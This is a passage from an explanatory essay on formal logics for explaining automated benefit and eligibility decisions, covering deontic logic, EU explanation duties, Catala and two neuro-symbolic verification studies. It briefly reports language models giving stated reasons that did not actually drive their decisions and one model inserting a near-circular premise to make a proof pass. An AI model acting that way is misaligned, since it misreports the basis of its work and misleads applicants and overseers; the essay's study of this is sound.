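1. Suppose a stronger logic has both properties. It then has a sentence φ that no first-order sentence can express.
2. For every number n, there are two structures that agree on all first-order sentences with up to n nested quantifiers ("all" and "some"), although φ is true in one and false in the other.
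3. By compactness, there are two such structures that match without limit. Whichever member one picks from either structure, the other has a counterpart, however often one repeats this.
4. By the Löwenheim–Skolem property, both can be countable. One can then go through the two lists and pair off all their members, so the structures are exact copies of each other.
5. No sentence is true in one of two exact copies and false in the other, which contradicts line 2.

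Pearce cites two extensions that each lose one property. One of them, L(Q₁), adds the quantifier "there are uncountably many". It keeps compactness for countable sets of sentences but loses the Löwenheim–Skolem property, because "there are uncountably many things" has no countable model.

The other extension, Lω₁ω, allows "and" and "or" to join a countably infinite list of statements. It keeps the Löwenheim–Skolem property but loses compactness. For example, it can express "there is at most one applicant, or at most two, or at most three", continued infinitely, as a single sentence. That sentence contradicts the infinite set "there is at least one applicant", "there are at least two", and so on. But every finite part of the combined set has a model, so no finite list of these premises is enough to show the contradiction.

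An office with a finite file will hardly need either extension. The theorem doesn't affect KD, because one can translate KD into first-order logic by talking about worlds explicitly. KD is also decidable, unlike first-order logic.

The more practical drawback is the computation required. In Liu and Lorini's logics, checking whether a formula can be true takes polynomial time if the list of features is finite and fixed. If the supply of features is unlimited, the problem is NP-complete for a known classifier. For an unknown classifier, the only upper bound they give is nondeterministic exponential time. Even a short list can require a lot of computation, since five yes-or-no features allow more than four billion yes-or-no classifiers.

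### Does the base logic still matter?

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) seems to support the view that the underlying logic hardly matters once the operators are chosen. It embeds first-order logic, KD and two logics of conditional obligation in a single classical higher-order logic, and switches between them as needed. A language model translates an explanation into the chosen logic, a theorem prover checks it, and the model may revise it up to three times.

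The test covered 103 examples, about half typical of bioethics, and used GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both long since superseded. The best result was 80 verified explanations, using GPT-4o with the logic KD. First-order logic produced fewer verified explanations overall but did best on commonsense reasoning. The two logics of conditional obligation led to more syntax errors.

So the results depended on the logic even though all four logics shared the same host, because the host only describes their models and each embedded logic keeps its own consequence relation. But a verified explanation isn't necessarily a good one. In one example, a patient confused by fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment. To complete the proof in KD, the model added a premise that comes close to assuming the conclusion, namely that one ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the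 reason against treatment no longer counts.

Operators give only limited protection against contradictions and exceptions. In variant D, the office could write "the first register lists her as a student" and "the second lists her as a non-student", with an operator for each register. These statements are consistent even in classical logic. But to decide about the allowance, the office has to conclude something about her, not just about the registers. If it accepts both entries as true, it has s and ¬s again, and every statement follows in classical logic.

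Exceptions lead to a similar problem. Suppose the office must pay people on low incomes, O(p/l), and must not pay students on low incomes, O(¬p/l ∧ s). Åqvist's systems allow both, but all three also yield a strange conclusion:

1. O(p/l) (premise)
2. O(¬p/l ∧ s) (premise)
3. O(s → ¬p/l) (from line 2, by an axiom of all three systems)
4. O(¬s/l) (from lines 1 and 3)

According to line 4, people on low incomes have a duty not to be students. Separate strict rules led to much the same mistake in classical logic. Åqvist's systems treat the exception as a violation because the best worlds for people on low incomes contain no students.

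The drafter can avoid this by putting the exceptions into the condition, as in O(p/l ∧ (¬s ∨ c)), but then has to rewrite the rule for each new exception. Ciabattoni and colleagues instead add a test on top of the logic that cancels an obligation if a more specific permission applies. The underlying systems remain monotonic, so this part of the explanation comes from the added test. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) builds defaults into the same framework as conditional norms, so a program can also reason by default about the facts that trigger an obligation.

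## Decisions under statute: logics in use

So far the allowance office's only reason to explain its decisions has been that it wants to be accountable. In the European Union the law may also require an explanation, and a court can then ask whether it was good enough.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows them if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. A benefit office would normally rely on such a law. Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

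The leading interpretation of that phrase is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which left the refusal unexplained. The Court held that:

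- She has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.
- The explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used.
- A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- For profiling of this kind, it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

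The agency can't simply call all of this a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets a person demand an explanation from whoever uses the system, which here is the office. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that an official makes based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

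Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which kept Article 86's original date but postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) confirms that these include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can invoke Article 86 before then. Public authorities that already use such systems may have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

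The allowance program might not be an AI system under the Act. The recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people but include those that infer from encoded knowledge, and a logic program arguably does both.

None of these provisions names a logic. The Court of Justice said that the GDPR's phrase can cover "a wide range of 'logics'", but it meant procedures and principles for using data, not formal systems. The amended AI Act has a code for symbolic AI and expert systems, to help specify what certifying bodies are competent to assess. That code doesn't distinguish between logics either.

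The duties still affect how an office can use the logic it has chosen. For example, if a program uses default negation to pay the travel refund in variant A, the office shouldn't give the classical explanation, "whether or not you are a student", because the program didn't apply that principle.

In classical logic, an office can easily meet the duty to identify the data used by giving a minimal set. With defaults, it would also have to mention missing data, such as the absence of any record of a child. The Court's suggestion about different data amounts to a contrastive or counterfactual explanation, which an office can compute in several logics. The Court doesn't want every step, so a tool that reconstructs a short derivation from the rules actually applied would probably be acceptable, even if the solver searched in a different order.

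### Rules first, exceptions later

Programmers were translating statutes into logic long before these duties existed. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues wrote a large part of the 1981 Act as rules for Prolog, an older logic programming language that also uses default negation. Much of the Act defines who is a citizen by listing conditions, which suits rules of the form "conclusion if conditions". Prolog could run these rules directly, and software built around it could show which rules had led to an answer.

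The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a parent who is a citizen or settled, "unless the contrary is shown". Default negation fits this wording almost exactly, because the statute itself sets out what to assume if nobody knows who the parents are. It fits other sections less well. For example, the Act counts people as settled if they ordinarily live in the country without any immigration restriction on how long they may stay. A program that reads "without" as default negation treats a parent as unrestricted whenever no restriction is on file, although the Act doesn't authorise that assumption.

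The law professor Sarah Lawsky argues in *A Logic for Statutes* (2017) that default logic is a better model of statutory reasoning than classical logic. Statutes tend to state a general rule and put exceptions in later provisions. American tax law, for example, lets people deduct interest, then denies the deduction for personal interest, then restores it for certain home mortgages. The allowance rule has the same structure. Default logic can keep such provisions separate, which is closer to the text and to how lawyers read it than combining them into a single classical condition. In Carnap's terms, this is mainly an argument from similarity.

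Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko followed Lawsky when they designed the programming language Catala, which they presented in *Catala* (2021). Each rule can have exceptions, and those can have exceptions of their own. To apply a rule, the program does the following:

1. Evaluate the exceptions.
2. If exactly one of them gives a result, use that result.
3. If more than one does, stop and report a conflict.
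4. If none does, check the rule's own condition. If it is true, use the rule's result. Otherwise the rule gives no result.

Catala reports an error where Reiter's default logic would allow two extensions. It also checks exceptions before the general rule, so an exception that leaves out the rule's conditions can apply too widely. If the exception for students with children has only the condition "cares for a child", the program pays every parent without checking income. The drafter has to write "has a low income, is a student and cares for a child".

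Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on a section of the US tax code about profits from selling a home and on French family benefits. Lawyers and programmers worked together, placing the code next to the legal text it implements, and found a bug in the official French implementation.

Catala's defaults determine which rule takes precedence, but not what to assume when a fact is missing. In variant A, someone has to enter whether the applicant is a student before the program can produce any decision. Two systems can therefore both use "defaults" and still treat an incomplete file differently.

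### Checking the explanation against the law

In the United States, county offices that decide on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, must send applicants a notice explaining the legal basis for the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, first posted in December 2025, check these explanations rather than make the decisions themselves. Their method has three steps:

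1. OpenAI's o1, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken, translates each provision of the CalFresh regulations into a formal rule, which the system stores with its section number.
2. From a published appeal decision, software extracts the facts, the outcome and the county's explanation, and o1 translates the explanation as well.
3. An SMT solver, a program for classical logic with arithmetic, checks whether all of this can be true together. If not, it returns a small set of conflicting statements, including the sections involved.

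In one case, a man living alone earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The county ended his food assistance because his income was over the limit, which the researchers entered as $2,082. The solver found the outcome and its explanation satisfiable. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver returned "unsatisfiable" and identified the section on income.

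They did the same with 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver gave the expected verdict for about 98 per cent of the 100 originals and altered copies, and its only errors concerned student status. It was less precise in identifying the section at fault. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and superfluous answers, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the solver consistently included the right section. If so, about two-thirds of the sections it named in the income cases were superfluous.

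The test was also easy, because every faulty explanation was artificial and contradicted its own outcome. An official could spot the error in "you are eligible because your income is too high" without a solver. The results therefore don't show whether the method would catch the mistakes that counties actually make.

The bigger problem is that a "satisfiable" verdict shows only that the explanation and outcome don't contradict the encoded rules and facts, not that the outcome follows from them. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla nevertheless conclude that an explanation with this verdict "can function as a legally admissible justification".

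In variant B, the classical allowance rule is l ∧ (¬s ∨ c) → e, and the file contains l and s. A refusal and a grant are each satisfiable, because the file does not record whether she has a child. Both letters therefore pass the check, although at most one can be right. A refusal for an invented reason, such as owning a yacht, would also pass, since nothing in the rule or the file contradicts it.

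To justify a refusal, the office should instead use the solver to check whether the statute and the facts are consistent with a *grant*. If they aren't, the refusal follows. The altered copies in the experiment come close to this test, but they also include the county's explanation as a premise. A county that made up a rule against yacht owners could then use that rule to "prove" its refusal. The office has to leave the explanation out when it checks whether the law supports the outcome.

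An "unsatisfiable" verdict is more informative. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla interpret it to mean that the explanation fails to justify the outcome under the encoded rules, which does not establish whether the applicant was entitled.

### Recording what the system assumed

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), published in September, presents a system that makes its treatment of missing facts explicit. The system, VERDICT, decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial:

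1. A language model translates the trial's criteria into formal conditions and looks in the patient's record for evidence on each.
2. The system marks each condition as *observed* if the record settles it, *imputed* if a written policy supplies a value, and *unresolved* otherwise.
3. An SMT solver checks whether the criteria are consistent with the observed and imputed values. If they are, the patient counts as eligible, and the system lists the values it assumed for the unresolved conditions.
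4. A related solver finds a smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision. The paper calls these the pivotal conditions.
5. A language model puts the result into words.

The solver uses classical logic, but the policies function as defaults. A policy such as "if no child is on file, assume there is none" supplies ¬c in variant B, and the system withdraws ¬c if a birth certificate arrives. Because the system labels the value as imputed, the student can see that the refusal depends on an assumption.

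The four systems would treat the student in variant B differently if her file doesn't mention a child:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Prolog program with default negation | Refusal, because it can't show that she has a child |
| Catala | No decision until somebody enters whether she has a child |
| CalFresh checker | Accepts a letter granting the allowance and a letter refusing it |
| VERDICT without a policy on children | Eligible, on the stated assumption that she has a child |
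| VERDICT with the policy above | Not eligible, with "no child" marked as imputed |

Counting a patient as eligible whenever the missing information *could* be favourable makes sense when a clinician will then examine the candidates. A benefit office using the same standard would pay the student in variant B, as it might under circumscription. The solver also returns only one smallest set of changes, so the student might learn that leaving her course would reverse the refusal, but not that caring for a child would too.

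The researchers compared VERDICT with systems that leave the decision to a language model. The figures are F1 scores for eligibility decisions.

| Test | Language model | VERDICT | Best system without a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552 patient–trial pairs | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| 363 patient–trial pairs | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
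| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

The second set is better evidence because people judged eligibility in it, whereas a panel of GPT-5 judges labelled the first and a clinician checked only a sample. All the patient records were synthetic. On the second set, another system that combines a language model with a solver scored 0.700, 0.700 and 0.470, so adding a solver doesn't by itself improve decisions. The researchers attribute the difference to how VERDICT divides the task, including its separate treatment of missing evidence.

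The differences in accountability were larger. Even when the language models received the missing-data policies already applied to each condition, their final decisions agreed with the policies in only 71 to 81 per cent of cases. In another test, the researchers changed patients' records to remove the reasons a system had given for rejecting the patients. The language-model systems then reversed their decisions in only 27 to 65 per cent of cases, which means many of the decisions didn't depend on the stated reasons. A clinician who audited a sample found about 80 per cent of the changed records valid. For VERDICT, a theorem guarantees the reversal, but only for the formal version of the record.

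A clinician also compared explanations without knowing which system had produced them. VERDICT's won 24 of 32 comparisons, tied five and lost three.

### Errors in translation

The researchers traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the second set's labels:

- 31 came from filling in missing evidence differently from the people who made the labels.
- 14 came from labels that used a looser idea of eligibility.
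- 10 came from mistranslated text.
- 3 came from criteria that nobody could check from a patient's record.
- 1 came from an incomplete trial description.

Mistranslation thus affected 2.8 per cent of the 363 decisions. The most common difficulty, as in variant A, was what to assume when information is missing from the file, and better translation wouldn't remove it.

Translation errors are still dangerous because nothing later in the process corrects them. A sound logic guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises mean the same as the statute. Suppose a language model overlooks the clause about children and translates the allowance rule as "people on low incomes are entitled if and only if they are not students". In variant C the program then refuses the allowance with a valid proof. The minimal set contains the mistranslated rule, so the applicant could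 find the mistake, but only by comparing that rule with the statute.

The CalFresh study appears to contain an error of this kind. The rule o1 produced makes a household ineligible if its income exceeds the limit for its size. But the appeal decision reproduced in the paper states that this test doesn't apply to certain households, including those with an elderly or disabled member. It also gives two limits for a person living alone, $1,354 and $2,082, depending on their status under the scheme. Neither detail affected the man in the example, who was over both limits and had nobody elderly or disabled in his household. But if a county correctly approved a 70-year-old whose income was over the limit, the solver would report the approval as unsatisfiable and cite a section number in support.

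This is the earlier problem of separate strict rules, and the choice of logic contributes to it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla translate the regulations one provision at a time, but an exception may be in a different provision from its rule. With classical logic, the model therefore has to find every exception before it writes the rule. With defaults, a reviewer can compare the program with the statute provision by provision, as the lawyers working on Catala did. Default logic makes this kind of mistranslation easier to notice and repair, though it doesn't prevent it either.

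Mistakes about rules also affect more people than mistakes about facts. A language model that misreads a payslip causes a wrong decision for one applicant, but if it misreads the statute, everyone to whom the rule applies gets the same wrong decision, and the program's perfect consistency makes the result look more trustworthy. The office therefore has good reason to have a lawyer approve each rule, which is necessary only once for each version of the law.

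To help with that review, the office can have two people or models translate the statute independently, then use a solver to find a case in which the two versions disagree. If one version lacks the clause about children, the solver will produce the case of a student on a low income who cares for a child, and the lawyer can look up what the statute provides for her. But if both versions contain the same mistake, the solver will find them equivalent.
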